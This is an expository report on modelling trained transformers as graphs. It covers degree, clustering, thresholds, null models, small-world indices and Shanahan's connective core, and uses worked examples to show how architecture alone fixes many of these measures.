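# Representing a trained transformer as a graph: nodes, edges, thresholds and null models

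## Transformers, graphs and the measures used on them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Some researchers use a method from neuroscience to study how the parts of a trained transformer work together. They represent the model as a graph, which is a set of nodes with links called edges between pairs of them. They can then check whether the graph has hubs, which are nodes with far more connections than the rest, and whether it is a "small world", with tight local clusters and short routes between distant nodes. They can also check whether it has a connective core, Murray Shanahan's term for a densely interlinked and central set of nodes through which the rest of a network communicates.

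Researchers have to construct a graph from a trained transformer, and the same model can yield many graphs, which can differ in where the hubs are or whether there are any. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built two graphs on the same 144 components of one small model, one from its learned weights and one from its activity as it processed text. Across the pairs of components they compared, the correlation between edge strengths in the two graphs was −0.03, so a hub in one graph need not be a hub in the other.

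### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small is a convenient running example because it is tiny by current standards. It is the smallest of the four versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI trained for *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are common words and word fragments, from a vocabulary of 50,257. It takes in at most 1,024 tokens at a time and predicts the next one.

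The model first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. This vector passes through 12 layers, each with an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum of the original token vector and these outputs the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

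Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel, so the model has 144 in all. A head has four learned matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ settle where the head looks, the value matrix $W_V$ extracts what it copies, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes the copy into the residual stream. If $x_i$ is the residual vector at position $i$, the head computes

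$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

The softmax turns raw scores into positive shares that add up to one, so $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. A position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The 64 is the dimension of each head's space, 768 divided by 12.

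The MLP processes each position separately. In GPT-2 Small it has 3,072 neurons per layer, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), or 36,864 in the whole model. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the residual stream and applies GELU, a function that lets large positive values through and keeps negative ones near zero. It then multiplies its fixed output vector by the result and adds that to the stream. Before a head or neuron reads from the stream, the model rescales the vector, a step called layer normalisation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) writes out this step in full for GPT-2 Small.

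The residual stream makes it hard to draw a transformer as a graph. Attention heads have no direct connections like the nerve fibres between brain regions, because everything passes through the same stream, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. Elhage and colleagues recover a kind of connection between any two layers, however far apart, by multiplying the matrix the earlier layer uses to write to the stream by the matrix the later layer uses to read from it. The product, which they call virtual weights, describes how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. By the middle of GPT-2 Small, 18,432 neurons have written to the stream, 24 for each dimension, so their outputs have to overlap.

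A researcher also cannot simply take the 768 dimensions as nodes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation could create or remove hubs among the dimensions.

Larger models have the same parts in greater numbers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six of them. The largest is a Mistral model with 88 layers, each containing 96 heads and 28,672 neurons. In total, it has 8,448 heads and about 2.5 million neurons, which gives more than three trillion possible pairs of neurons.

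### Measures on a graph

An edge can be binary, meaning it is either present or absent, or weighted, meaning it also has a strength. It can also be directed, running from one node to another, or undirected. Direction matters in a transformer because a head can influence only later layers. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and in 9,504 of those the two heads are in different layers, so the earlier head could feed the later one.

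Rubinov and Sporns (2010), in *Complex network measures of brain connectivity*, collected the measures that most later studies use. Take a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ undirected edges, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 if they do not, with $w_{ij}$ for the edge's weight. A node's degree is its number of edges, its strength is the sum of their weights, and the density of the graph is the share of possible edges that it contains:

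$$k_i = \sum_j a_{ij}, \qquad s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{2m}{n(n-1)} .$$

The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are themselves neighbours. With $e_i$ edges among the neighbours of node $i$,

$$C_i = \frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i-1)},$$

and $C_i = 0$ for a node with fewer than two neighbours. The clustering $C$ of the whole graph is the mean over its nodes.

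The distance $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes. (On weighted graphs a strong edge usually counts as a short one.) Averaging over all pairs gives the path length $L$, and averaging $1/d_{ij}$ gives the global efficiency $E$. Efficiency is the safer of the two when a graph has fallen into pieces, because two nodes with no path between them are infinitely far apart and simply add zero. Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node:

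$$b_i = \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{h \ne j \ne i} \frac{\rho_{hj}(i)}{\rho_{hj}},$$

where $\rho_{hj}$ counts the shortest paths from $h$ to $j$ and $\rho_{hj}(i)$ counts those that run through $i$.

A five-node graph is small enough to work all of this out by hand. Nodes A, B and C form a triangle, and a tail runs from C to D to E. The edge weights are 0.9 for A–B, 0.8 for A–C, 0.7 for B–C, 0.6 for C–D and 0.5 for D–E.

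| Node | Degree | Strength | Clustering | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2.1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| D | 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| E | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The graph has 5 of 10 possible edges, a density of 0.5. Its clustering is 7/15, or 0.47. The ten distances add up to 17, so the mean distance $L$ is 1.7, and the global efficiency $E$ is 0.72. C has the highest degree, strength and betweenness, but which node ranks second depends on the measure. D has the same degree as A and B, lower strength than both, and higher betweenness because node E can reach the others only through D.

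A community is a group of nodes with many edges inside it and few leading out. The usual score for a division into communities is modularity,

$$Q = \sum_u \left(f_u - g_u^2\right),$$

where $f_u$ is the share of all edges that lie inside community $u$ and $g_u$ is that community's share of the total degree. The square is the share of edges that one would expect inside the community if edges fell at random between nodes of these degrees. Splitting the example into {A, B, C} and {D, E} gives $(0.6 - 0.49) + (0.2 - 0.09) = 0.22$. On large graphs an algorithm has to search for a good division, and it may miss the best one.

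### Thresholds

Measures such as degree need a graph in which some edges are missing. But many constructions give a number for every pair of nodes, so researchers apply a threshold, deleting the weaker edges and often setting the weights of the rest to 1.

The cut-off can decide which node is the hub. If the other five pairs of nodes in the example are also joined, by edges of weight 0.1, every node has degree four and there is no hub. A cut-off of 0.5 leaves the triangle with its tail, and C is the hub. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 leaves only A–B and A–C, which makes A the hub.

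An absolute threshold sets a fixed cut-off for edge weights, such as 0.5. A fixed-density threshold keeps a set share of the edges, such as the strongest half. Both can keep the same edges in a single graph, but they can give different results when graphs are compared. In a second network whose weights are all half as large, an absolute threshold of 0.5 would delete every edge, while a fixed density of one half would keep the same five edges.

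In *Introduction to correlation networks*, Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) criticize both absolute thresholds and fixed densities. Under an absolute threshold, density varies between networks, and denser graphs tend to have shorter paths and higher clustering simply because they are denser. A fixed density removes this difference, but in a network with weak correlations overall, it includes edges that may be noise. It also means that differences in density can't be a finding. Rubinov and Sporns say the choice of threshold is often arbitrary and recommend measuring a network over a broad range of thresholds. It seems that a claim about hubs should at least hold across that range.

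### Null models and the small-world index

Whether a clustering of 0.47 is high depends on how many nodes and edges the graph has and how the edges are distributed. The graph can be compared with a null model, which is a set of graphs that keep chosen properties of the real one and are otherwise random. If the random graphs score as high as the real one, the properties they share with it are enough to explain the score.

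The simplest null model keeps only the numbers of nodes and edges. Degree-preserving rewiring also keeps every node's degree, by repeatedly picking two edges and swapping their ends. In the example, replacing B–C and D–E with B–D and C–E preserves all five degrees but breaks the triangle, leaving a square with E attached to it.

The small-world index compares clustering and path length with a null model in a single number. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, divide one ratio by the other, and Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, who apply the idea to attention heads, use efficiency in place of path length:

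$$S = \frac{C/C_{\text{null}}}{L/L_{\text{null}}}, \qquad S_E = \frac{C}{C_{\text{null}}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{\text{null}}} .$$

Values above 1 count as small-world. Only six graphs have the same node degrees as the five-node example, so one can list the whole null model. Three have the example's shape, a triangle with a tail, and three are a square with a hanging node. Their mean clustering is 0.23, half that of the example, while their path lengths and efficiencies barely differ from the example's. This gives $S = 1.94$ and $S_E = 1.98$, both well above 1. But the three graphs with the example's shape would have the same scores, so an index above 1 means little without the spread of the null model around its mean. For borderline cases, Humphries and Gurney test against 1,000 random graphs.

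$S_E$ also depends on the null model. It drops to 1.46 when the example is compared with all 252 graphs that have five nodes and five edges, whatever their degrees. The null model must suit the claim being tested. Degree-preserving rewiring cannot show that C's degree is unusually high, because C has degree three in every rewired graph. It is also a poor standard for correlation graphs, in which high clustering arises even from random data.

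The index also falls towards 1 as a graph fills with edges, whatever the graph's structure. Across the 27 real networks to which Humphries and Gurney fitted a trend, it grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, so a difference between a small model and a large one may reflect size. Their results also depend on how clustering is defined. A freshwater food web scored 1.7 when they counted triangles over the whole graph and 0.74 when they averaged over nodes. Rubinov and Sporns warn that very high clustering can push the index above 1 even where paths are long, and they want both clustering and path length reported. Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2016), in *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks*, object that the standard measures depend on density and ignore edge weights, and propose a replacement.

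### Nodes, edges and what to keep

Anyone who turns a transformer into a graph has to choose what the nodes are, what an edge means and which edges to keep.

The nodes may be attention heads, neurons, tokens or internal features extracted from the model's activity. Rubinov and Sporns advise against grouping units with different connections into one node, and say that networks divided into nodes in different ways generally cannot be compared quantitatively. By that standard, a small-world index for GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and one for its 36,864 neurons measure different quantities.

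An edge can stand for a physical route, a correlation or a causal effect, and these are easy to confuse once each is a number in a matrix. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines two graphs on the same neurons: a static graph, whose edges are the absolute values of the weights, and an activation graph, which multiplies each weight by the input that arrives on it. A large weight whose input is zero is a strong edge in the static graph but no edge in the activation graph. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses edges that score how strongly two heads interact. The meaning of an edge also limits what betweenness can show. A signal could travel along a path of physical connections, but a path through a correlation graph is only a chain of associations. A node in the middle of many such chains may not pass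 anything on, as a connective core would have to.

Some researchers keep all the edges, some apply a threshold and some prune by estimated importance. For GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, a density of 10% keeps 1,029 of the 10,296 possible edges, or about 14 per head. A density of 1% keeps only 102. Connecting 144 nodes takes at least 143 edges, so at that density some pairs of heads have no path between them.

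## The connective core in brain wiring data

Shanahan's connective core comes from research on animal cognition. He wanted to know how a brain can combine skills it has never combined before, and he found the outline of an answer in global workspace theory. In that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and share information through a common workspace, which Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, define as a "functional hub of binding and propagation". This definition describes what a workspace does but not the wiring that could do it. In *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, an overview of his research, Shanahan writes that he expected the wiring to form a communications infrastructure, with hubs that collect information from all over the brain and distribute it again.

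### Coalitions that compete for a channel

Shanahan (2012), in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, gives the example of a crow named Betty, who bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket out of a tube. He suggests that this joined two kinds of expertise that Betty's brain had not associated before, bending pliable materials and using tools to get food. He calls a temporary group of cooperating brain processes a coalition. Directly wiring all possible partners together would take too many connections. A small set of hubs, closely linked to one another and central to the whole network, would avoid this problem because any process could influence any other through the hubs.

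Shanahan gives this core three roles. The first is to broadcast activity. When Betty sees the wire, activity in the visual areas can reach the core and spread from there through the forebrain, activating processes for pushing, pecking or prodding. The second is to couple distant processes to each other. The third is to make coalitions of processes compete, because the core's capacity is limited. One coalition briefly excludes the others, then breaks up and gives way to another that uses the same core regions.

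Wiring data bear on this proposal because a brain region, Shanahan argues, can directly influence only the regions it connects to. The pattern of connections is therefore good evidence of how influence flows. Internet cables, by contrast, reveal little about who is communicating with whom, because the packets of one message can take different routes. A wiring diagram of the brain can show that a shared channel exists, but only recordings of activity could show coalitions competing for it and taking turns on it.

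### Scoring a candidate core

Shanahan and Wildie (2012), in *Knotty-Centrality*, turned the idea of a dense and central core into a number. For a set $S$ of nodes in a directed graph,

$$KC(S) = \frac{E_S}{N_S(N_S-1)} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{b_i}{\sum_{j} b_j},$$

where $E_S$ is the number of edges between members of the set, $N_S$ is the number of members, and $b_i$ is the betweenness of node $i$ in the whole graph. The fraction in front is the density inside the set. (In an undirected graph, each edge counts twice, once in each direction.) The sum is the set's share of all the betweenness in the graph. A set with no internal edges scores 0 however central it is. To score 1, a set needs every possible internal edge and all of the betweenness. On a complete graph, where every betweenness is zero, the score is undefined.

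A graph with 12 nodes shows how the two factors interact. Nodes A, B and C form a triangle. A also links to D, B to E and C to F, and D, E and F each link to two end nodes that have no other links. A lies between the three nodes on its own branch and the eight nodes elsewhere, so the shortest paths of 24 pairs run through it. The same is true of B and C. D lies between its two end nodes and the nine nodes elsewhere, and between the end nodes themselves, so the shortest paths of 19 pairs run through it. The same is true of E and F. The counts for these six nodes add up to 129.

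| Candidate set | Internal edges | Density | Share of betweenness | Knotty-centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, E, F | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| A to F | 6 of 15 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The six nodes A to F account for all the betweenness, but they have few edges among themselves and score lower as a set than the triangle. No other set scores higher either, so the triangle is the graph's knotty centre, Shanahan and Wildie's term for the set with the highest score. Degree could not have identified the triangle, because all six nodes have degree three.

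Scoring every set of nodes is possible only on tiny graphs, since even 52 nodes form about 4.5 quadrillion sets. Shanahan and Wildie's algorithm takes the ten nodes with the highest betweenness, scores every subset of them, and then adds further nodes as long as the score rises. It can stop at a good set and miss a better one, although shuffling the search order did not improve the result on their brain data. Shanahan and Wildie then divide the best score by the average best score of random graphs with the same degrees. A ratio above 1 means the core is more pronounced than the degrees alone would produce.

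### The cores they found

The cat data came from tracer studies, in which anatomists inject a substance into the brain and follow it along the nerve fibres. Shanahan and Wildie used 52 cortical regions of one hemisphere and found a knotty centre of 13 regions. It contains all 11 regions whose degree is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and all eight whose betweenness is more than one standard deviation above the mean. A compact version of the score, which favours small sets, cuts the core to nine regions but keeps all eight with high betweenness. The choice of measure therefore makes little difference for the cat.

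The compact score makes more difference for the human brain. That graph has 66 cortical regions, with links estimated from diffusion-imaging brain scans of five people. The knotty centre includes over 40% of the regions, which is a lot for a core, and the compact score reduces it to 11 regions. Hagmann and colleagues, who produced the data, had already identified a structural core of 14 regions by other means, but only six of the 11 belong to it. The cat graph scored higher than the human graph relative to the random graphs, but Shanahan and Wildie caution that the two datasets came from different methods and are not directly comparable.

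*Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) compiles four decades of pigeon tracer studies into a graph of 52 regions and 344 directed connections, 13% of those possible. Five regions are hubs, standing out on both degree and betweenness. The knotty centre consists of three of these hubs and one non-hub region. The other two hubs, one of them in the hippocampal formation, are left out because they have too few links to the other three. The paper still proposes all five hubs as the connective core, with "qualified support" from knotty-centrality, although only three qualify if "densely interlinked" is read strictly.

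Their small-world index shows how a null model can go wrong. The index was 1.40 against random networks with the same degrees, but only 1.04 against random networks that were supposed to match just the numbers of nodes and edges. They report a mean path length of 1.76 for the simpler null model, which is impossible for a network with 344 connections. In such a network, 87% of node pairs have no direct link and are at least two steps apart, so the mean cannot fall below 1.87. The reported values fit random networks with about twice as many edges as the pigeon network, so the 1.04 probably reflects this mismatch rather than the pigeon's wiring.

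Shanahan and Wildie also computed the score for the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes. Its knotty centre is a group of four nodes with degrees between 4 and 7, while the highest degree in the network is 19. The four nodes have four of their six possible links and account for 4.7% of the betweenness. Their score is only 0.03, but that is still high compared with equivalent random graphs. A long path adds to the betweenness of every node along it, so in a network with long paths even a heavily used node has a small share of the total. Raw scores from networks with different path lengths therefore can't be compared.

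In a co-authorship network of 1,589 network scientists, the knotty centre has eight members. In computer-generated networks, a pronounced knotty centre appeared when Shanahan and Wildie routed all traffic between communities through a central community. Dividing the network into communities was not enough to produce one.

### Other definitions of a core

A rich club is a set of high-degree nodes that link to one another more than their degrees predict. *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex* (Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns, 2012) reports one in the macaque. To find one, researchers measure the density of edges among all nodes above some degree and divide it by the average density among the same nodes in degree-preserving random graphs. The 12-node example has no rich club. Its six nodes of degree three have 18 edge ends between them, and the six end nodes can take up only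 six. The other 12 must join each other, so every rewired graph has at least six edges among the high-degree nodes, and the example has only this minimum. In larger networks, Shanahan and Wildie likewise found no rich club in those they built around a knotty centre, although those they built around a rich club also had a knotty centre.

Other definitions divide the whole network into a core and a periphery. The best known, by Borgatti and Everett, compares it with an ideal pattern that Rombach, Porter and colleagues (2012), in *Core-Periphery Structure in Networks*, describe: core nodes link to everything, and peripheral nodes link only to the core. Kojaku and Masuda (2017), in *Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network*, proved that no network can show this pattern beyond what its degrees explain. Let $\Delta_{cc}$ be the number of edge ends inside the core minus the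 number expected in random graphs with the same degrees, and define $\Delta_{pp}$ for the periphery and $\Delta_{cp}$ for the edges between them in the same way. The core's total degree is fixed, so any extra edge ends inside it must come out of its links to the periphery. The same holds for the periphery, which gives

$$\Delta_{cc} = -\Delta_{cp} = \Delta_{pp}.$$

A core that is denser than expected therefore comes with a periphery that is also denser than expected, whereas a core-periphery structure should have a sparse periphery. Kojaku and Masuda use a karate club with 34 members as an example. The standard algorithm finds a core whose members look closely linked, but this core has 10 internal edge ends, fewer than the roughly 26 predicted from its members' degrees.

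A core and its periphery can pass this test only as part of a larger network. *Constraints on Meso-Scale Structure in Complex Networks* (2024) gives the condition for a simple case, in which the periphery has no internal edges and neither group has edges to the rest of the network. The number of edge ends inside the core, multiplied by the number of edge ends in the rest of the network, must exceed the square of the number of core-periphery edges. Each additional edge between the core and its periphery makes the condition harder to meet.

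A connective core should be densely connected inside and also well connected to the rest of the graph. A degree-preserving null model can confirm an excess of one kind of connection or the other, but never both, because $\Delta_{cc} = -\Delta_{cp}$ for any set of nodes and the rest of the graph. If the core's members link to each other more than their degrees predict, they must link to the rest less than their degrees predict. How well the core connects to the rest of the graph therefore needs a separate test.

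Some definitions of a core use routes instead of density. In *Density-based and transport-based core-periphery structures in networks*, Lee, Cucuringu and Porter (2013) delete each edge in turn, find the shortest detour between its two ends, and add to the path score of each node along the detour. They compared this score with betweenness and with a density-based core score on a social network of 62 dolphins. The top five by path score and the top five by core score share four dolphins, while the top five by betweenness share only one dolphin with either list. Betweenness favours nodes that bridge communities, which need not belong to a dense core. Knotty-centrality partly corrects for this by requiring links within the set.

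### Why the question had an answer for brains

These measures need many missing edges. Shanahan wrote in 2012 that all brain networks are sparse, but later tracer studies found many more connections. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* (Magrou, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) puts the density of links between cortical areas at 62% in the macaque and marmoset and 97% in the mouse. In the mouse, almost any set of areas is densely connected and almost every pair is linked without an intermediary, so a knotty centre would depend on the few missing links. Diffusion imaging, the source of the human data, cannot show the direction of a connection, is poor at detecting that one is absent, and tends to produce complete or nearly complete graphs. In macaques, where researchers could compare it with tracing, connection strengths from the two methods had a correlation of 0.59, which fell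 by half when the strongest quarter of the traced connections was excluded.

The nodes also have to stay the same from one situation to the next. Anatomical regions and their fibres do, at least over the course of a task, but graphs of brain activity are less stable. *Connective Core Structures in Cognitive Networks* compared people at rest with people doing two mental tasks, and found that part of the core persisted across all three conditions and part changed.

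Many of the links between brain regions carry signals both ways. Of the pigeon brain's 52 regions, only the five hubs rank in the top ten for both incoming and outgoing connections. A core needs both kinds because it has to collect information as well as spread it.

### Requirements for a transformer

Shanahan's proposal can be turned into four requirements for a graph of a transformer.

| Requirement | What would meet it | What would fall short |
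|---|---|---|
| Density within the core | More edges among its members than a suitable null model produces | Several hubs that rarely link to each other |
| Centrality | Many routes between other parts of the model run through it | High betweenness in a graph whose edges carry no signals |
| Broadcast | It takes in information from many parts and influences many others, on varied inputs | Wide reach on a single prompt |
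| Dependence | Disabling it disrupts communication between other parts more than disabling comparable sets does | A simulated loss of efficiency on the graph alone |

A single set of nodes has to meet all four. In the 12-node example, deleting A, B and C leaves 9 of the 36 remaining pairs connected, while deleting D, E and F leaves only 3. A test of dependence alone would therefore select D, E and F, even though they have no links to each other. Neuroscientists have mostly had to simulate such damage. *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* describes simulations in which weakening the links within the human rich club reduced the network's efficiency more than weakening random links did. Those results are calculated from the wiring diagram, whereas in a transformer a researcher can switch off the actual components and measure the effect.

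Edge direction is the harder problem. A head can influence only later layers, so no two heads can influence each other in both directions within one pass, and information can return to the first layer only through the text the model produces. At most half of the $N_S(N_S-1)$ directed edges in any set can therefore exist, so knotty-centrality cannot exceed 0.5, and heads in the same layer lower the limit further. A fair score would count only the edges that the architecture allows. Broadcast also needs a one-way form, in which earlier components write to the core and later ones read from it. Researchers have tested this form for the J-space, the word-linked activity patterns that play a workspace-like role in Anthropic's models.

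## The complete weight graph, where every node has the same degree

The most direct graph of a transformer has an edge for every learned weight. Its nodes are the units that the weights connect, such as the dimensions of the residual stream and the MLP neurons. The transformer's designers choose these connections before training starts. In this respect the graph differs from the tracer maps of the cat and the pigeon, for which anatomists had to discover which regions connect, though it looks like the closest thing a model has to those maps.

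### The same wiring before and after training

Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, built graphs of this kind so that a second neural network could take a language model's weights as input and predict facts about the model. For their proofs, they define a "weightless graph", which keeps the nodes, the edges and the type of each edge but drops the values of the weights. The architecture alone determines this graph, so models of the same design share it, whatever text they were trained on and even if their weights are random.

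The effects of training are in the weights. Wolanowsky and colleagues trained 4,000 small models on Shakespeare, then trained half of them further on Wikipedia. The extra training did not add or remove any connections, so a model's unweighted graph is the same before and after. When the edges included the weights, their network identified the further-trained models with 86% accuracy.

In GPT-2 Small, each MLP neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so all 36,864 neurons have degree 1,536. One MLP layer with its inputs and outputs makes a graph of 4,608 nodes and about 4.7 million edges. Every edge joins a neuron to an input or an output, so the graph has no triangles and its clustering is zero. Any two nodes without an edge between them are two steps apart, which gives a mean path length of 1.56. Adding the residual connection as a direct edge from each input to the matching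 output creates triangles, but raises the clustering only to 0.0007.

A graph of attention heads looks very different, although it says just as little about training. Suppose that an edge links each pair of heads in different layers, as the residual stream allows. For $L$ layers of $H$ heads,

$$k = H(L-1), \qquad \text{density} = \frac{H(L-1)}{HL-1}, \qquad C = \frac{H(L-2)}{H(L-1)-1}, \qquad \text{path length} = 1 + \frac{H-1}{HL-1}.$$

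The clustering formula comes from counting the edges between a head's neighbours. Each neighbour shares an edge with $H(L-2)$ of the $H(L-1)-1$ others, because that many are in a different layer from it. The path length exceeds 1 only because two heads in the same layer are two steps apart.

Simpler networks have edges only between adjacent layers, so they have no triangles either. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with 784 pixel inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has 1,040 edges, while the mean over all nodes is 440. Ranking by degree would make these 256 neurons the hubs, but their high degree comes from the number of pixels in the image.

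| Graph | Nodes | Degree | Density | Clustering | Mean path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small's heads | 144 | 132 | 0.923 | 0.916 | 1.08 |
| GPT-2 Small's neurons, linked across layers like the heads | 36,864 | 33,792 | 0.917 | 0.909 | 1.08 |
| Heads of the 88-layer Mistral model | 8,448 | 8,352 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 1.01 |
| One GPT-2 Small MLP layer with its inputs and outputs | 4,608 | 1,536 or 3,072 | 0.445 | 0 | 1.56 |
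| Image classifier before pruning | 1,818 | 256 to 1,040 | 0.242 | 0 | 2.18 |

The layer sizes alone determine every value in this table. Random graphs with the same number of nodes and edges as the graph of heads have a clustering of about 0.923 and the same path length. The small-world index is therefore 0.99, so the heads' high clustering and short paths don't indicate a small world.

The graph of the mouse cortex has a density of 97%, which makes it about as dense as the graph of GPT-2 Small's heads. Its missing links are an empirical finding about the mouse, whereas the links missing between heads are the pairs within a layer, which the architecture rules out.

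Training does remove edges from some networks. Pruning during training, for example, sets most of the weights to exactly zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, so the edges in use vary from token to token.

### Direction and knotty-centrality

If the edges are directed, the number of incoming and outgoing edges a head has depends only on its layer. A head in layer $\ell$ of GPT-2 Small has $12(\ell-1)$ incoming edges and $12(12-\ell)$ outgoing ones. Incoming edges therefore rise from 0 in the first layer to 132 in the last, and the reverse holds for outgoing edges. Ranking heads by incoming edges would put all the hubs in the last layer, while ranking them by outgoing edges would put all the hubs in the first.

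Betweenness is zero for every head in the directed graph. Each head has a direct edge to every later head and no path to any other, so no shortest path has a node in the middle. Shanahan and Wildie's knotty-centrality is therefore undefined, as it is for a complete graph.

It is defined if the edges have no direction. The shortest paths between two heads in the same layer then run through all 132 heads in the other layers, and every head ends up with 1/144 of the total betweenness. For a set $S$ of $N_S$ heads, the score becomes

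$$KC(S) = \text{density}(S) \times \frac{N_S}{144}.$$

A set with one head from each layer has every possible internal edge, but its score is only 12/144, or 0.083. Adding heads raises the score, up to 0.923 for all 144, so the knotty centre is the whole model.

Even the compact score is the same for any two smaller sets that take the same number of heads from each layer, and there are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to take six heads from every layer. Other measures of this graph have the same problem, because swapping two heads in one layer leaves the graph unchanged. No measure can therefore rank one of those heads above the other, even if training has made one essential and the other useless.

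The image classifier's centre is smaller but no more informative. When edges run from input to output, the best-scoring set is all 768 neurons in the first three hidden layers, with a score of 0.22. They score highest because they lie between the pixels and the outputs, which was already true before training.

### Strength in place of degree

The obvious fix is to keep the weights on the edges and use strength instead of degree. Neurons in the same layer can then have different strengths, and those strengths can change as the network learns. Knotty-centrality also has a weighted version, which replaces betweenness with a weighted form.

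The graph that Filan and colleagues use first appeared in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which its authors have since marked as superseded. Its nodes are the pixels, neurons and outputs of an image classifier. Each edge joins two nodes in adjacent layers and is weighted by the absolute value of the network weight between them. The graph omits the biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its input. The paper uses "degree" for what this report calls a neuron's strength.

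The 2020 study looked for clusters of neurons rather than hubs. It divided each network into clusters and scored the division by its normalised cut,

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_u \frac{\text{edge weight leaving cluster } u}{\text{total strength of cluster } u},$$

so a lower score means better-separated clusters. With four clusters, a score of 2 means that on average half of a cluster's edge weight leads out of it.

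The researchers trained ten networks on each of three image sets (handwritten digits, clothing and photographs of objects) and pruned 90% of the weights. They then compared each network with 320 shuffled copies, which had the same weights in each layer but in random positions. Without dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, seven digit networks, all ten clothing networks and one photograph network had better-separated clusters than all their copies. Five photograph networks had worse-separated clusters than all their copies. With dropout, all the digit and clothing networks and nine photograph networks had better-separated clusters than all their copies.

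These differences are fairly small. The mean score was 1.73 for the clothing networks with dropout and 2.01 for their shuffled copies, so about 43% of a cluster's edge weight led out of it, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The paper describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Networks with fresh random weights scored between 2.3 and 2.45, far above the trained ones, but pruning accounts for much of that gap. When the researchers trained networks on random images with random labels, which the networks could not learn, pruning still lowered the mean score from 2.34 to 2.09, and the shuffled copies scored 2.08. Anyone who compared the trained networks only with fresh ones would have mistaken this effect of pruning for an effect of learning. But in all ten cases, networks that memorised a smaller set of random labels beat every one of their shuffled copies,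 so learning seems to have an effect beyond that of pruning.

Filan and colleagues extended the work to larger image classifiers trained by others, which were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But the result depends on the number of clusters. When they divided small pruned networks into two clusters instead of four or more, none was clearly more clusterable than its shuffled copies. They studied only image networks, so the findings may not carry over to language models.

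Shuffling also evens out the strengths of the neurons, so a network with a few very strong or barely connected neurons could differ from its shuffled copies for that reason alone. Filan and colleagues found an extreme case in some networks trained with a penalty on large weights, where small groups of neurons had almost no connection to the rest. The scores fell close to zero, and they retrained those networks. A more serious problem for anyone looking for hubs is that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their neurons have different strengths.

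### Trading weight between input and output

Many recent models, including the Llama family, use gated neurons called SwiGLU neurons. Such a neuron has three weight vectors: a gate $g$, an input vector $u$ and an output vector $d$. For a residual vector $x$, it adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,d$$

to the residual stream, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. Multiplying $u$ by a positive number $c$ and dividing $d$ by $c$ leaves this contribution unchanged for every input, because the two factors cancel. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves this neuron by neuron, with a separate $c$ for each. (If the input side has a bias, it needs the same factor as $u$.)

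The neuron's strength does change. Suppose its absolute input weights add up to $a$ and its absolute output weights to $b$, and set aside the gate weights, which stay the same. After the rescaling, its strength is

$$s(c) = ca + \frac{b}{c} \ge 2\sqrt{ab}.$$

If one neuron has $a = 6$ and $b = 4$, and another has $a = 5$ and $b = 3$, their strengths are 10 and 8. Multiplying the second neuron's input weights by 4 and dividing its output weights by 4 raises its strength to 20.75, making it the hub. Since $s(c)$ can take any value from $2\sqrt{ab}$ upwards, rescaling can also give every neuron in the layer the same strength, which removes the hubs. None of these changes affects the model's predictions.

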